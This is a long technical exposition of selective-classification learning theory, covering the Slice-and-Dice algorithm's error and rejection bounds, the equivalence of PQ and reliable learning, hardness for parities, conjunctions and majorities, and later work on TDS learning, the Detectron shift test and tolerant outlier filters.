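In the example, each call must be accurate to about 0.021%, and each round wrongly rejects at most about 0.042% of P. The union bound holds however the rejected regions overlap, so their combined probability under P is at most M · ε₀/M = ε₀, which is 5%.

This sum covers only points with true label 0. The part can also contain training points with true label 1, on which c is wrong. The learner may output 1 on these without making a mistake, so the algorithm can reject all of them. These points account for the extra term in the lemma.

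### Adding up the chances of failure

Each call may fail with probability δ₀/M, or about 0.01% in the example. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the M calls fails is at most δ₀.

The calls are not independent, because earlier results shape the sample for each later call. But a one-sided learner's guarantee must hold for every distribution of labelled examples, so a call that gets new examples fails with probability at most δ₀/M, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Averaging over the earlier outcomes leaves this bound unchanged. If the loop stops before some round, the call in that round cannot fail. The union bound does not require independence, so the probability that any of the M calls fails is at most δ₀.

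Even if the 120 calls failed independently, the bound on the probability of at least one failure would only fall from 1.25% to 1.24%.

The algorithm needs new examples because its old ones would already have influenced which test points remain, so the learner's guarantee would no longer apply. Rejectron can reuse a single sample because its proof covers every classifier it could return.

### Why the loop does not stop too early

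If the loop ends because the remaining test points have probability at most ε₀ under Q, then the probability of wrongly answering 0 is also at most ε₀. The loop can also end because g outputs 1 on less than a fraction ε₀/2 of the remaining test points, in which case the proof compares g with the target f.

On the artificial sample, f has no false positives (see section 4), and its only false negatives are the test points on which it outputs 0. Since test points make up half of the sample, the false negative rates satisfy

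FN(f) = ½ · Pr[f(x) = 0] and FN(g) ≥ ½ · Pr[g(x) = 0],

where x is a random remaining test point. The target belongs to C, so the learner must nearly match it: FN(g) ≤ FN(f) + ε₀/(2M). Combining these and switching from 0s to 1s gives

Pr[f(x) = 1] ≤ Pr[g(x) = 1] + ε₀/M < ε₀/2 + ε₀/M ≤ ε₀.

In the example, the answer 0 is therefore wrong on less than 2.54% of the remaining test points. This step requires the target to be in C. Otherwise, the learner could satisfy its guarantee by matching a much worse rule, and the loop could stop with many errors left.

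### Combining the two halves

The full algorithm first fits c with error at most ε/4 on P, then runs both halves. The table lists how much each piece may contribute.

| Quantity | Formula | For ε = 20%, δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Error of c on P | ε/4 | 5% |
| Accuracy parameter of each half, ε₀ | ε/4 | 5% |
| Calls in each half, M | (2/ε₀)·ln(1/ε₀), rounded up | 120 |
| Accuracy of each call | ε₀/(2M) | 0.021% |
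| Failure probability of each call | δ/(4M) | 0.010% |
| Share of P that each half rejects | ε/4 + ε/4 = ε/2 | 10% |
| Error on Q that each half adds | ε/4 | 5% |

The classifier rejects a point if either half does, so by the union bound it rejects at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of P. A wrong answer is either a wrong 0 or a wrong 1, and each half limits one kind. The error rate on Q is therefore at most ε/4 + ε/4 = ε/2, which is half the theorem's bound.

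The February 2021 preprint by Kalai and Kanade swaps the last two rows, with ε/2 for the errors that each half adds on Q and ε/4 for its rejections on P. The lemma supports the order in the table, because the second ε/4 comes from the mistakes of c on P, which can only add rejections. The theorem holds either way, because one rate is at most ε and the other at most ε/2, but the order matters to a user who cares about the rates separately. The preprint also has two smaller, harmless slips, as its formula for false positives includes a term for test points, which should be zero, and it does not round M up.

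### Where the count is too generous

The total of ε for rejections counts the mistakes of c twice, because it allows ε/4 for them in each half. But each mistake lies in only one part, depending on whether c outputs 0 or 1 there. All of them together have probability at most ε/4 under P, so the total rejection rate is at most

ε/4 + ε/4 + ε/4 = 3ε/4,

or 15% in the example.

The proof's bound is also loose for a second reason. Each learner's false positives are limited to a share of the training points in its own part, but the proof treats this limit as a share of all of P. The two parts together make up P, so the wrong rejections in both parts add up to at most ε/4, rather than ε/4 in each. This lowers the total bound to ε/2, or 10%. If one part has probability below ε₀ under P and the algorithm rejects all of it, the total bound is 3ε/4 again.

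The error rate on the test side can come close to the full 10% only if both loops run until almost no test points remain. In that case the classifier answers on at most 10% of Q, and its answers may all be wrong. If both loops end because g finds too little to reject, the error rate is below 2.54%, since the two sets of remaining test points do not overlap. A user can see how each loop ended and so knows which limit applies.

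The sharper count also suggests a better division of the budget. If c has error at most 2% and each half runs at 9%, the rejection rate is at most 2% + 9% + 9% = 20% and the error rate is at most 18%. Each half then needs at most 54 calls, and each call must be accurate to 0.083% instead of 0.021%. Making c more accurate adds little work by comparison, because it takes only one call, with accuracy 1%.

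Most runs will need far fewer than 120 rounds. In case A of the interval example, where every training label is 0, the first call finds (5,10] and the second finds nothing more. Only the first call causes rejections, so the classifier rejects at most 0.042% of P. Both calls still have to be accurate enough for 120 rounds, because the number of rounds needed isn't known in advance.

One way to avoid this is to give the i-th call accuracy ε₀/(2i(i + 1)) and failure probability δ₀/(i(i + 1)). The sum of 1/(i(i + 1)) is at most 1 for any number of calls, so the totals stay within ε₀ and δ₀. The argument for stopping still works. In the example, the first three calls would need accuracies of 1.25%, 0.42% and 0.21%. From the eleventh call on, the requirement would be stricter than with equal shares.

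### Replacing exact probabilities with estimates

The lemma assumes that the algorithm knows exactly how much of P lies in the part, how much of Q remains there, and how often g outputs 1 on the remaining test points. Kalai and Kanade omit the details of replacing these probabilities with estimates, but the argument is not hard to see.

Suppose the algorithm estimates the first two probabilities to within ε₀/4 and compares them with 3ε₀/4 instead of ε₀. It estimates the third to within ε₀/8 and still compares it with ε₀/2. Four facts then follow, provided that the estimates are as accurate as intended:

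- If the algorithm rejects a whole part, the part has probability below ε₀ under P.
- If a loop ends because few test points remain, their probability under Q is at most ε₀.
- If a loop ends because g finds too little, the true share is below 5ε₀/8. Adding ε₀/M still gives less than ε₀.
- If a round rejects something, it removes at least a share 3ε₀/8 of the remaining test points.

The limits on errors and rejections therefore still hold. Each round makes slightly less progress, and the loop may continue until the remaining probability is ε₀/2. In the example, the maximum number of calls in each half rises from 120 to 197, and the required accuracy tightens from 0.021% to 0.013%.

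Estimates can also fail. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of "yes" answers in m independent draws differs from the true probability by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−2mt²). Each half makes about 400 estimates. If half of δ₀ is divided among them, each may fail with probability at most 0.0016%. The most demanding kind of estimate then needs about 150,000 test points. Reducing that failure probability a thousandfold would take only about 60% more points, because the sample size grows with the logarithm of 1/δ.

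The disjunction learner of Kalai and colleagues already used this method in 2009. Each of its estimates takes (2/ε²)·ln(2M/δ) examples, or about 2,200 in the 33-round example from section 2. In one of their 2026 algorithms, Klivans and colleagues divide δ by a constant times T^10 for each estimate, where T is the number of stages. This is far more cautious, but the tenth power only multiplies the logarithm of T by ten.

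The algorithm also has no fixed running time, because it gets a point from a part by drawing until one lands there. Its average running time is polynomial, but some runs can take much longer. A run exceeds 4/δ times the average with probability at most δ/4, so stopping the program at that limit adds at most δ/4 to the probability of failure. Adding δ/4 for fitting c and δ/4 for each of the two halves gives a total bound of δ.

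### The price in examples

Substituting M into the accuracy of each call gives the general price:

ε₀/(2M) = ε₀²/(4·ln(1/ε₀)).

To reach ε₀, the algorithm needs learners accurate to somewhat less than ε₀²/4. Since ε₀ = ε/4, where ε is the user's target, the required accuracy is ε²/(64·ln(4/ε)).

The number of examples a call needs depends on the learner. With unlimited computing time, a learner could consider only the rules with no false positives on its sample and choose the one with the fewest false negatives. To bring its false negative rate within α of the best, it generally needs on the order of d/α² examples, as in agnostic learning. The table compares this with Rejectron, which needs about d/ε² examples of each kind. All example counts omit constants and logarithmic factors.

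| Target ε | Calls in each half at most | Accuracy of each call | Examples per call | Examples for Rejectron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 0.021% | 23 million × d | 25 × d |
| 10% | 296 | 0.0042% | 560 million × d | 100 × d |
| 2% | 2,120 | 0.00012% | 720 billion × d | 2,500 × d |

The total for Slice-and-Dice is even higher because each call needs new examples, and getting one example from a rare part can take up to 1/ε₀ draws. Judged against the lower bound of Goldwasser and colleagues, Rejectron is close to optimal, while this version of Slice-and-Dice is far from it.

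Part of the gap comes from how the proof measures progress. Rejectron measures each round against the whole test sample, so its limit of 1/ε rounds contains no logarithm. Slice-and-Dice measures each round against only the test points that remain. It could instead stop when g would remove less than ε₀/2 of all of Q. The comparison with f would still work, and the example would need at most 40 calls per half instead of 120.

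A larger part comes from using one accuracy parameter for both kinds of mistake. False positives add up over the rounds, so they need a strict limit, but false negatives matter only in the round that ends the loop, where coming within ε₀/4 of the best rule would be enough. With separate parameters, the learner described above would need about d·ln(1/α)/α examples for the false positives and 16d/ε₀² for the false negatives. For a target of 20%, each call would need roughly 47,000 × d examples instead of 23 million × d.

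The same change helps when only an agnostic learner is available. Section 2 turned such a learner into a one-sided learner by altering labels, which requires agnostic accuracy α²/2, or about 2 × 10^(−8) in the example, and on the order of 10^15 × d examples per call. Weighting false negatives by about α would require accuracy of only αε₀/4, or about 2.6 × 10^(−6), and on the order of 10^11 × d examples. Even the larger number of examples is polynomial in 1/ε, which is all the definition of PQ learning requires.

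## What the 2021 equivalence says about computing time

Slice-and-Dice runs in polynomial time for any class C whose two one-sided learners run in polynomial time. Kalai and Kanade also proved the converse, that one can build both one-sided learners for C from a PQ learner for C. PQ learning and reliable learning therefore take the same computing time up to polynomial factors, so an algorithm or a hardness result for one carries over to the other.

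### From a PQ learner to a one-sided learner

A one-sided learner must handle arbitrary labels, but a PQ learner works only if some rule in C labels all the data correctly. The proof resolves this mismatch by giving the PQ learner only labels that a rule in C could have produced.

Let D be any source of labelled examples, and let c₊ be the best rule in C with no false positives on D. The positive reliable learner works as follows.

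1. Let P be the distribution of inputs with label 0, and Q the distribution of inputs with label 1.
2. Give the PQ learner examples from P, with their labels of 0, as training data.
3. Give it an equal blend of P and Q, without labels, as test data. Run it with accuracy ε/4 to get a selective classifier h.
4. Return the classifier g that outputs 0 where h answers 0, and outputs 1 where h answers 1 or abstains.

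The PQ guarantee applies with c₊ as the target because c₊ outputs 0 on every input with label 0 and so agrees with all the training labels. It may disagree with many test labels, but the PQ learner never receives those.

As in section 3, the blend extends the guarantee to errors on P, so the error rates on P and Q add up to at most ε/2.

A false positive of g is an input with label 0 on which h abstains or answers 1. Since c₊ outputs 0 there, an answer of 1 counts as an error on P. Hence

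FP(g) ≤ (rejection rate on P) + (error rate on P) ≤ ε/4 + ε/2 = 3ε/4.

A false negative of g is an input with label 1 on which h answers 0. If c₊ also outputs 0 there, it is a false negative of c₊ too. If c₊ outputs 1, then h has made an error on Q. Hence

FN(g) ≤ FN(c₊) + (error rate on Q) ≤ FN(c₊) + ε/2.

Turning abstentions into 1s is safe because h rarely abstains on inputs with label 0, and on inputs with label 1 the change gives the right label.

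In the coin-toss example from section 2, labels are 1 on [2,3], random on (3,4.5] and 0 elsewhere on [0,10]. P then has no points in [2,3], but 29% of the blend lies there. The training labels are all 0 and do not show whether the target is 1 on [2,3], so the PQ learner has to abstain on most of that interval. It cannot abstain on much of (3,4.5], which holds 9% of P, so it predicts 0 on most of it. Changing the abstentions to 1s makes g close to the rule that is 1 exactly on [2,3], which is the best rule with no false positives.

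If less than an ε/2 fraction of the examples have label 1, the learner can return the always-0 rule, and if less than an ε/2 fraction have label 0, it can return the always-1 rule. Otherwise it needs at most 2/ε draws on average to get an example with a given label. Exchanging 0 and 1 throughout gives the negative reliable learner.

This direction is cheap, since it takes one call with accuracy ε/4, while Slice-and-Dice may need hundreds of far more accurate ones.

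### Between PAC and agnostic learning

A one-sided learner is also a PAC learner when the labels contain no noise, and the reduction in section 2 turns an agnostic learner into a one-sided one. The equivalence therefore makes PQ learning at least as hard as PAC learning and at most as hard as agnostic learning, up to polynomial factors. The three tasks need polynomially related numbers of examples, so any large gap between them must be in computing time.

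Three classes of rules on n yes-or-no attributes suggest that such gaps exist. Each rule uses some of the attributes. A parity is 1 if an odd number of them are present, a conjunction is 1 if each has its required value, and a majority is 1 if more than half are present. The table gives the running times of the fastest learners that Kalai and Kanade or Kanade and Thaler report for arbitrary distributions. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors in the exponents and treats ε as fixed.

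| Class | PAC learning | PQ learning | Agnostic learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parities | polynomial | polynomial | no polynomial-time learner known |
| Conjunctions | polynomial | 2^√n | 2^√n |
| Majorities | polynomial | 2^√n | 2^n |

Nobody has proved that any of these gaps exists. A proof would also show that P does not equal NP, because if P equalled NP, a computer could quickly find the best rule in each class for any sample.

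### Parities are easy until the noise is two-sided

Each input is a string of n bits, and we add two inputs bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. The parity of a sum is then the sum of the parities. If a test input is a sum of training inputs, its label must be the sum of their labels.

For example, suppose the training inputs are 1100 with label 1 and 0110 with label 0. Their sum is 1010, so 1010 has label 1 + 0 = 1. The parities on the attributes {1}, {2,3}, {1,4} and {2,3,4} are the four that fit the training data, and all four output 1 on 1010. On 0001, the first two output 0 and the other two output 1, so the data do not determine the label.

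Kalai and Kanade's learner predicts a label for inputs in the span of the training inputs, which is the set of all their sums, and abstains on the rest. In this example, it predicts labels for 0000, 1100, 0110 and 1010, and rejects the other 12 inputs, including 0001. It uses Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, to find a parity that fits the training data and to check whether an input lies in the span. For parities, the resulting classifier is the same as Rivest and Sloan's, which abstains wherever two fitting rules disagree. It makes no errors on any Q and does not need the unlabelled test data.

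To bound the rejection rate on P, Kalai and Kanade consider a random parity among those that fit the data. On any input outside the span, half of the fitting parities output 1 and half output 0. The random parity is therefore wrong on half of the rejected inputs on average, so some fitting parity has an error rate of at least half the rejection rate. With enough training examples, every fitting parity has error at most ε/2 with probability at least 1 − δ, and then the rejection rate is at most ε. There are 2^n parities, so the bound for finite classes from section 1 gives

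2(n·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε

examples. For 100 attributes, ε = 2% and δ = 5%, that is 7,232. This grows as 1/ε, not 1/ε², which is possible because the square-root lower limit in section 3 comes from a different class.

The converse theorem turns this into a simple positive reliable learner for parities. The learner outputs 0 on the span of the training inputs with label 0, and 1 everywhere else. Any parity with no false positives is 0 on those inputs, so it is also 0 on their span. The learner therefore misses no more positives than that parity does, no matter how many of the 1 labels are wrong. Reliable learning also requires C to contain the always-1 rule, which is not a parity but becomes one if a bit that is always 1 is appended to every input.

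An agnostic learner must also cope with wrong labels of both kinds. Suppose each label is independently wrong with probability 10%. Gaussian elimination adds labels together. The sum of two labels is wrong 18% of the time, and the sum of ten is wrong 44.6% of the time, little better than a coin toss. The best parity still errs on only 10% of inputs, but nobody knows how to find a comparably good classifier in polynomial time, and several cryptographic systems depend on this difficulty. A one-sided learner does not help here because, if the inputs are uniform, every parity except the always-0 rule has false positives on such data, so the guarantee only requires the learner to do about as well as the always-0 rule.

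One-sided learning can run into the same problem when outputs are not just 0 or 1. In *Reliably Learning the ReLU in Polynomial Time*, Goel, Kanade and colleagues (2016) studied the ReLU, a common building block of neural networks that outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Their learner must rarely give a positive output where the label is 0, and must have low loss where the label is positive. For input vectors of length 1, they found a learner that runs in time 2^(O(1/ε)) times a polynomial in n. For yes-or-no attributes, a learner that runs in time polynomial in n for each fixed ε would also learn noisy parities on a slowly growing number of attributes, which is thought to be very hard. The problem likely arises because positive labels can be too high or too low, so the noise is no longer one-sided.

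### Conjunctions are easy to PAC learn but may be hard to PQ learn

*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) describes a simple PAC learner for conjunctions. It starts with all 2n conditions, "present" and "absent" for each of the n attributes, and deletes every condition that some positive example violates. For instance, the input 1100 with label 1 deletes the conditions "attribute 1 absent", "attribute 2 absent", "attribute 3 present" and "attribute 4 present".

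The learned rule keeps every condition in the target, so it is at least as strict as the target. Its 1s are therefore right on every input, including inputs from Q, but its 0s can be wrong. For example, if every positive training example happens to have attribute 5, the rule requires that attribute and may wrongly answer 0 on test inputs that lack it. A PQ learner for conjunctions only has to decide which of these 0s to withhold, but that decision is difficult.

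In Slice-and-Dice, that decision requires a positive reliable learner, and many of the 1s in its sample may fit no conjunction. Kalai and Kanade show that an efficient learner of this kind would PAC learn DNF formulas of polynomial size, a problem that Leslie Valiant posed in 1984 and that remains unsolved. Bshouty and Burroughs found a similar connection in 2005.

The argument first builds a weak learner, which is only slightly better than guessing. Suppose a DNF formula with s terms labels the data. Each term is a conjunction and outputs 1 only where the formula does, so it has no false positives. Together the terms cover every input with label 1, so at least one term covers at least a share 1/s of them. A positive reliable learner with accuracy 1/(20s) must nearly match that term, so its error rate is at most

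(1 − 1/s)·Pr[y = 1] + 1/(10s).

Let s be 10. If 48% to 52% of the labels are 1, this error rate is at most 0.9 × 52% + 1% = 47.8%. Otherwise, the always-0 or the always-1 rule has an error rate below 48%. Either way, the weak learner beats a coin toss by at least two percentage points. In general, its advantage is at least 1/(5s).

Boosting turns this advantage into an accurate classifier. It trains a series of rules, giving more weight to examples that earlier rules got wrong, and then combines the rules by vote. The weak learner works on every reweighted sample because the same formula still labels the data and the one-sided guarantee holds for every distribution. With AdaBoost, a widely used boosting algorithm, the vote misclassifies at most a fraction e^(−2γ²T) of the training examples after T rounds, where γ is the advantage. For γ = 2%, 5,757 rounds reduce this bound to 1%. The number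 of rounds grows as s², so the total time remains polynomial.

The disjunction learner from section 2 also leads to the same conclusion, and it needs only 53 rounds for s = 10 and ε = 1%.

How hard it is to PQ learn conjunctions therefore depends on how hard it is to PAC learn DNF. Kalai and Kanade cite two reasons to think DNF is hard to learn. First, a DNF learner would also learn every rule that depends on only about log n of the n attributes, which is another unsolved problem. Second, Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz proved in 2016 that DNF learning is hard if no efficient algorithm can certify that random logical formulas of a certain kind are unsatisfiable. In 2026 Klivans and colleagues extended hardness results for PQ learning to TDS learning, in which the learner may refuse the whole test set.

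### Majorities and one-sided polynomials

Kanade and Thaler found one-sided learners of both kinds for majorities, with running time about 2^√n. The equivalence implies that PQ learning of majorities takes about the same time for a fixed ε. Kanade and Thaler knew of no agnostic learner substantially faster than 2^n, the number of rules in the class, in 2014, and Kalai and Kanade still knew of none in 2021.

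The method replaces each rule with a polynomial in the attributes. A polynomial of degree k has at most about n^k coefficients, and a linear program can fit them to data. The lower the degree, the faster the learner. Write "present" and "absent" as +1 and −1, and the answers 1 and 0 in the same way. The required degree depends on how closely the polynomial must follow the rule:

- For PAC learning, it only needs the right sign. For a majority the plain sum of the attributes has the right sign, so degree 1 is enough.
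- For agnostic learning, it must be close to +1 wherever the rule is +1 and close to −1 wherever the rule is −1. For a majority of n attributes this takes a degree proportional to n.
- For positive reliable learning, it must be close to −1 wherever the rule is −1, but it may rise to any height where the rule is +1. For majorities a degree of about √n is enough.

To build such a one-sided polynomial, Kanade and Thaler use Chebyshev polynomials, which stay between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1 and rise very steeply beyond it. Take the majority of 101 attributes, and let t be their sum. Let G be the Chebyshev polynomial of degree 11, the square root of 101 rounded up, evaluated at 1 + 2t/101. The one-sided polynomial is

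p = G⁴/4 − 1.

If at most 50 attributes are present, t is negative, G lies between −1 and 1, and p lies between −1 and −3/4. If 51 are present, G jumps to about 4.5 and p to about 102. If all 101 are present, p exceeds 10^31. A polynomial for agnostic learning would have to level off near +1 instead, which requires a much higher degree.

The linear program requires p to be at most −1 + ε on every training example with label 0, and minimizes the total amount by which p falls short of +1 on the examples with label 1. Values far above +1 add nothing to this total, so the steep rise does no harm. The final classifier outputs 1 where p is at least 1 and 0 where p is at most −1. In between, it outputs 1 with probability (1 + p)/2 and 0 otherwise. Reversing the signs of the attributes and of the polynomial gives the negative reliable learner.

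The algorithm is far from practical, so the speed-up matters mainly as evidence that PQ learning can be easier than agnostic learning. With 101 attributes, p has degree 44 and can have about 3 × 10^29 coefficients. Trying every majority would mean checking 2.5 × 10^30 rules, only about nine times as many. With 10,001 attributes, p can have about 10^733 coefficients, and there are about 10^3,010 rules to check.

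The method also fails for some richer classes. A halfspace on yes-or-no attributes compares a weighted sum with a cut-off, and the method works well when the weights are whole numbers whose absolute values sum to much less than n². Some halfspaces with larger weights need polynomials of degree proportional to n for both positive and negative reliable learning, so the method is not much faster than 2^n time. DNF formulas have one-sided polynomials of degree about √n for positive reliable learning, but some need degree at least about n^(2/3) for negative reliable learning. PQ learning of DNF with this method would therefore take at least about 2^(n^(2/3)) time, while Klivans and Servedio's 2004 PAC learner takes about 2^(n^(1/3)).

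### Where the open problems stand in December 2026

AI systems overturned several hardness assumptions in 2026, but there is no sign of a polynomial-time algorithm for the problems behind these gaps.

Servedio reports that Valiant's running time of n^(O(k)) was still the best known in November 2025 for learning DNF formulas with a constant number k of terms. *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries* (2025) studies learners that can ask for the label of any input they choose, which PAC learners cannot do.

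In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether certain logical formulas can be satisfied, takes exponential time in the worst case. But the new 3-SAT algorithm takes more than polynomial time, as Root.cz explains in *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, so it does not by itself give an efficient DNF learner.

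Researchers still rely on the hardness of learning noisy parities. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm can recover a random parity from noisy labels. *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026) explains that, for uniform inputs, known reductions turn even adversarial noise into random noise, and that an algorithm by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman then solves the problem in subexponential time, which is still far slower than polynomial. If the parity involves only k of the n attributes, the best algorithm takes time n^(ck) for some c below 1, according to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025). NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) describes an attack on lattice-based encryption, which relies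 on a different problem.

The 2021 remark by Kalai and Kanade is the most recent clear statement on agnostic learning of majorities, and no faster learner appears to have been published since. *New Math from OpenAI*, by thezvi, lists the headline results of OpenAI's October release. None of them concerns any of these three problems, but the list covers only a few of the release's 722 manuscripts. A fast agnostic learner for parities or majorities, or a fast PAC learner for DNF, would remove one of the apparent gaps. The equivalence of PQ and reliable learning would still hold, because its proof does not assume that any problem is hard.

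## 2022 to 2026, faster learners for well-behaved training data

The hardness results in section 6 apply to learners that must work for every training distribution P. Researchers have since found faster learners by assuming P has a known, convenient shape, while the test distribution Q may still be anything. Usually P is the standard Gaussian, in which each of n coordinates independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, or the uniform distribution on inputs with n yes-or-no attributes.

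With P fixed, the boosting argument that made conjunctions look hard no longer applies, because a learner designed for a single distribution may fail on reweighted samples. A fixed P also allows the learner to fit a polynomial to the training labels by polynomial regression instead of using the ERM oracle. The amount of computation depends mainly on the degree k, because a polynomial in n variables can have on the order of n^k coefficients.

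### Refusing a whole test set

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, began with a more modest goal than PQ learning. In TDS learning, as they call it, the learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled examples from Q. It then either refuses the whole test set or returns a classifier that answers on every input. It must meet two conditions:

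- With probability at least 1 − δ, any classifier it returns has an error rate on Q of at most ε.
- If Q equals P, it returns a classifier with probability at least 1 − δ.

The learner may refuse whenever Q differs from P at all. In case A of the interval example, half of the test points lie on [0,5], where the training labels determine the correct label. A TDS learner still has to refuse all of them, because no classifier that labels every test point can guarantee an error rate below 25%.

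Checking whether Q equals P would take exponentially many examples in n. The learner instead compares moments, which are averages of products of coordinates, such as the average of x₁ or of x₁x₂². It works in two steps:

1. Estimate every moment of the test data up to a chosen degree, and refuse if any of them is not close to the same moment of P.
2. Otherwise, write the labels as +1 and −1, fit the best polynomial p of degree k to the training data, and answer with the sign of p.

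In the interval example, the mean is 2.5 under P and 5 under Q, so the learner refuses after checking the first moment. It also refuses in case B, even though the training labels there determine the answers above 5.

Matching moments limit how many test points can lie far from the training data. Under the standard Gaussian, the second, fourth and sixth moments in any direction are 1, 3 and 15. If the test data have a second moment of 1 in some direction, at most 4% of test points can lie more than 5 units from the centre in that direction, because a larger share would by itself push the second moment above 1. A fourth moment of 3 lowers this limit to 0.48%, and a sixth moment of 15 lowers it to 0.1%.

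To certify the classifier, the proof uses two "sandwiching" polynomials with p_down ≤ f ≤ p_up at every input, whose squared gap is small on average under P. They give

(p − f)² ≤ 2(p − p_down)² + 2(p_up − p_down)².

The right-hand side is a polynomial of degree 2k, so its average depends only on moments up to that degree. Under P, this average is small because p fits the labels and the sandwich is tight. If the moments of the test data match those of P, the average on the test data is nearly the same, so it is small too. Wherever the sign of p is wrong, (p − f)² is at least 1, so the error rate on Q is also small. An ordinary approximating polynomial would not be enough, because it could be far from f on inputs that are rare under P but common under Q.

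The learner does not need an ERM oracle, but it may require very many moments. With 100 coordinates, there are about 4.6 million moments of degree up to 4 and about 5 × 10^13 of degree up to 10. For halfspaces, the required degree grows roughly as 1/ε².

For a single halfspace with noise-free labels, Klivans and colleagues reduced the running time from about n^(1/ε²) to n^(O(log(1/ε))). If the training data contain enough examples of both labels, the learner can locate the boundary very precisely. It then checks that few test points fall where halfspaces close to the fitted one disagree. If nearly all training labels are the same, the boundary lies far out in an unknown direction. The learner then assigns that label to every point and uses moments of degree about log(1/ε) to check that few test points lie that far out in any direction.

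Even with a well-behaved P, TDS learning can be much harder than PAC learning. Monotone functions, where adding an attribute never changes the answer from 1 to 0, are one example. PAC learners for them take about 2^√n time under the uniform distribution, while Klivans and colleagues proved that every TDS learner needs 2^(Ω(n)) time. The same gap exists for convex sets under the Gaussian distribution.

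### A practical test for harmful shift

In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) adapted Rejectron into the Detectron, a practical test for deciding whether to trust a classifier on a whole test set. It warns when a deployed classifier may no longer work on new data.

They saw three obstacles to using Rejectron itself. It handles only two labels, its artificial sample grows with the square of the training set, and nothing in it prevents overfitting. The Detectron trains a new classifier to fit the training labels and to give the m test points any label other than the deployed classifier's. Each test point has weight 1/(m + 1), so all the disagreements together count for less than one training label. The Detectron trains up to five such classifiers, each using only the test points where all the earlier ones agree with the deployed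 classifier.

A neural network that trains for long enough can learn to disagree on almost any test set, so a high rate of disagreement is weak evidence of shift by itself. The Detectron therefore repeats the procedure 100 times on unused samples from P of the same size as the test set. It raises an alarm if the disagreement rate on the test set is higher than in 95% of those runs. A second version uses entropy, which measures how widely the classifiers spread their probabilities over the labels.

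Ginsberg and colleagues tried the test on new photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10, on tissue slides from unfamiliar hospitals (Camelyon17), and on heart-disease records from different health systems. The table gives the share of 100 random test sets on which the entropy version detected the shift, followed by the best result among seven other methods. All methods had a false alarm rate of 5%.

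| Data | 10 test points | 20 test points | 50 test points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 35%, best other 33% | 56%, best other 52% | 92%, best other 74% |
| Tissue slides | 97%, best other 42% | 100%, best other 62% | 100%, best other 89% |
| Heart records | 45%, best other 15% | 88%, best other 51% | 100%, best other 98% |

On ten photographs, the lead of two percentage points is smaller than the standard error of about five points. The lead on small sets of slides and heart records is far too large to be chance. No rival was best on all three kinds of data, so someone who had to choose one in advance would have done worse than it appears from the table.

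The results also show that the idea behind Rejectron can work with real networks. As the number of disagreeing classifiers grew, accuracy rose on the photographs where all of them agreed, so the photographs they disagreed on were mostly ones that the deployed classifier got wrong. But the Detectron does not limit the errors on a test set that passes, and with ten photographs it missed the shift in 65% of runs.

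### Removing outliers instead of refusing everything

The moment test of Klivans and colleagues is sensitive to tiny shifts. Suppose 99.9% of test points follow a one-dimensional standard Gaussian and the other 0.1% lie at 100. The fourth moment rises from 3 to about 100,000, so the learner rejects the whole test set.

*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Surbhi Goel, Abhishek Shetty, Konstantinos Stavropoulos and Arsen Vasilyan, 2024) removes such points and keeps the rest. This gave the first PQ learners for classes such as halfspaces that run in time polynomial in n for fixed ε. The proof above only requires that squared polynomials with a small average under P also have a small average over the accepted test points, so the moments don't have to match exactly. The learner can therefore reject points until the average of every squared polynomial of degree up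 to k over the remaining points is at most a fixed multiple of its average under P.

Let α be half the rejection rate on P that the user permits. The filter proceeds as follows:

1. Reject every input at which some polynomial takes an enormous value although its average square under P is at most 1.
2. Among the polynomials with average square at most 1 under P, find the polynomial q with the largest average square on the remaining test points. This is similar to finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, so the method is called spectral.
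3. If that average is at most about 50/α, stop.
4. Otherwise, find a threshold such that remaining test points with q² above it are at least 10/α times as common as points from P with q² above it. Reject every input above the threshold and return to step 2.

For example, let P be the standard Gaussian in ten dimensions. Suppose 95% of test points come from P and 5% lie 200 units out along the first axis. With a permitted rejection rate of 10%, α is 5%, so the filter stops at an average square of 1,000 and looks for regions that are 200 times as common in the test data as under P. The polynomial x₁ has average square 1 under P and about 2,001 on the test points. The filter rejects every input with |x₁| above about 3.66, which removes all the outliers and only 0.025% of P.

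There is always a threshold above which test points are at least 200 times as common as points from P. Otherwise, the average of q² on the test points would be at most 200, but it is above 1,000. The filter also rejects little of P. Each region it rejects has probability under P of at most 1/200 of the share of test points it newly removes. No test point is removed twice, so these shares sum to at most 1, and by the union bound the regions together hold at most 0.5% of P. Step 1 and sampling errors add a little to this total.

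Goel, Shetty and colleagues get a PQ learner by fitting a polynomial to the training labels with least squares and abstaining wherever the filter rejects. The table gives their running times when errors and rejections have the same limit ε, omitting constants and logarithmic factors in the exponents.

| Class | Training distribution | PQ learning | Tolerant TDS learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One halfspace, noise-free labels | Gaussian | n^(log(1/ε)) | n^(log(1/ε)) |
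| One halfspace | Gaussian or uniform | n^(1/ε⁴) | n^(1/ε²) |
| Intersections of ℓ halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform | n^(ℓ⁶/ε⁴) | n^(ℓ⁶/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | uniform | n^(log(s/ε)) | n^(log(s/ε)) |

The filter lets averages grow by a factor of about 1/ε, so PQ learning needs a sandwich that is tighter by the same factor. This raises the exponent for halfspaces from 1/ε² to 1/ε⁴.

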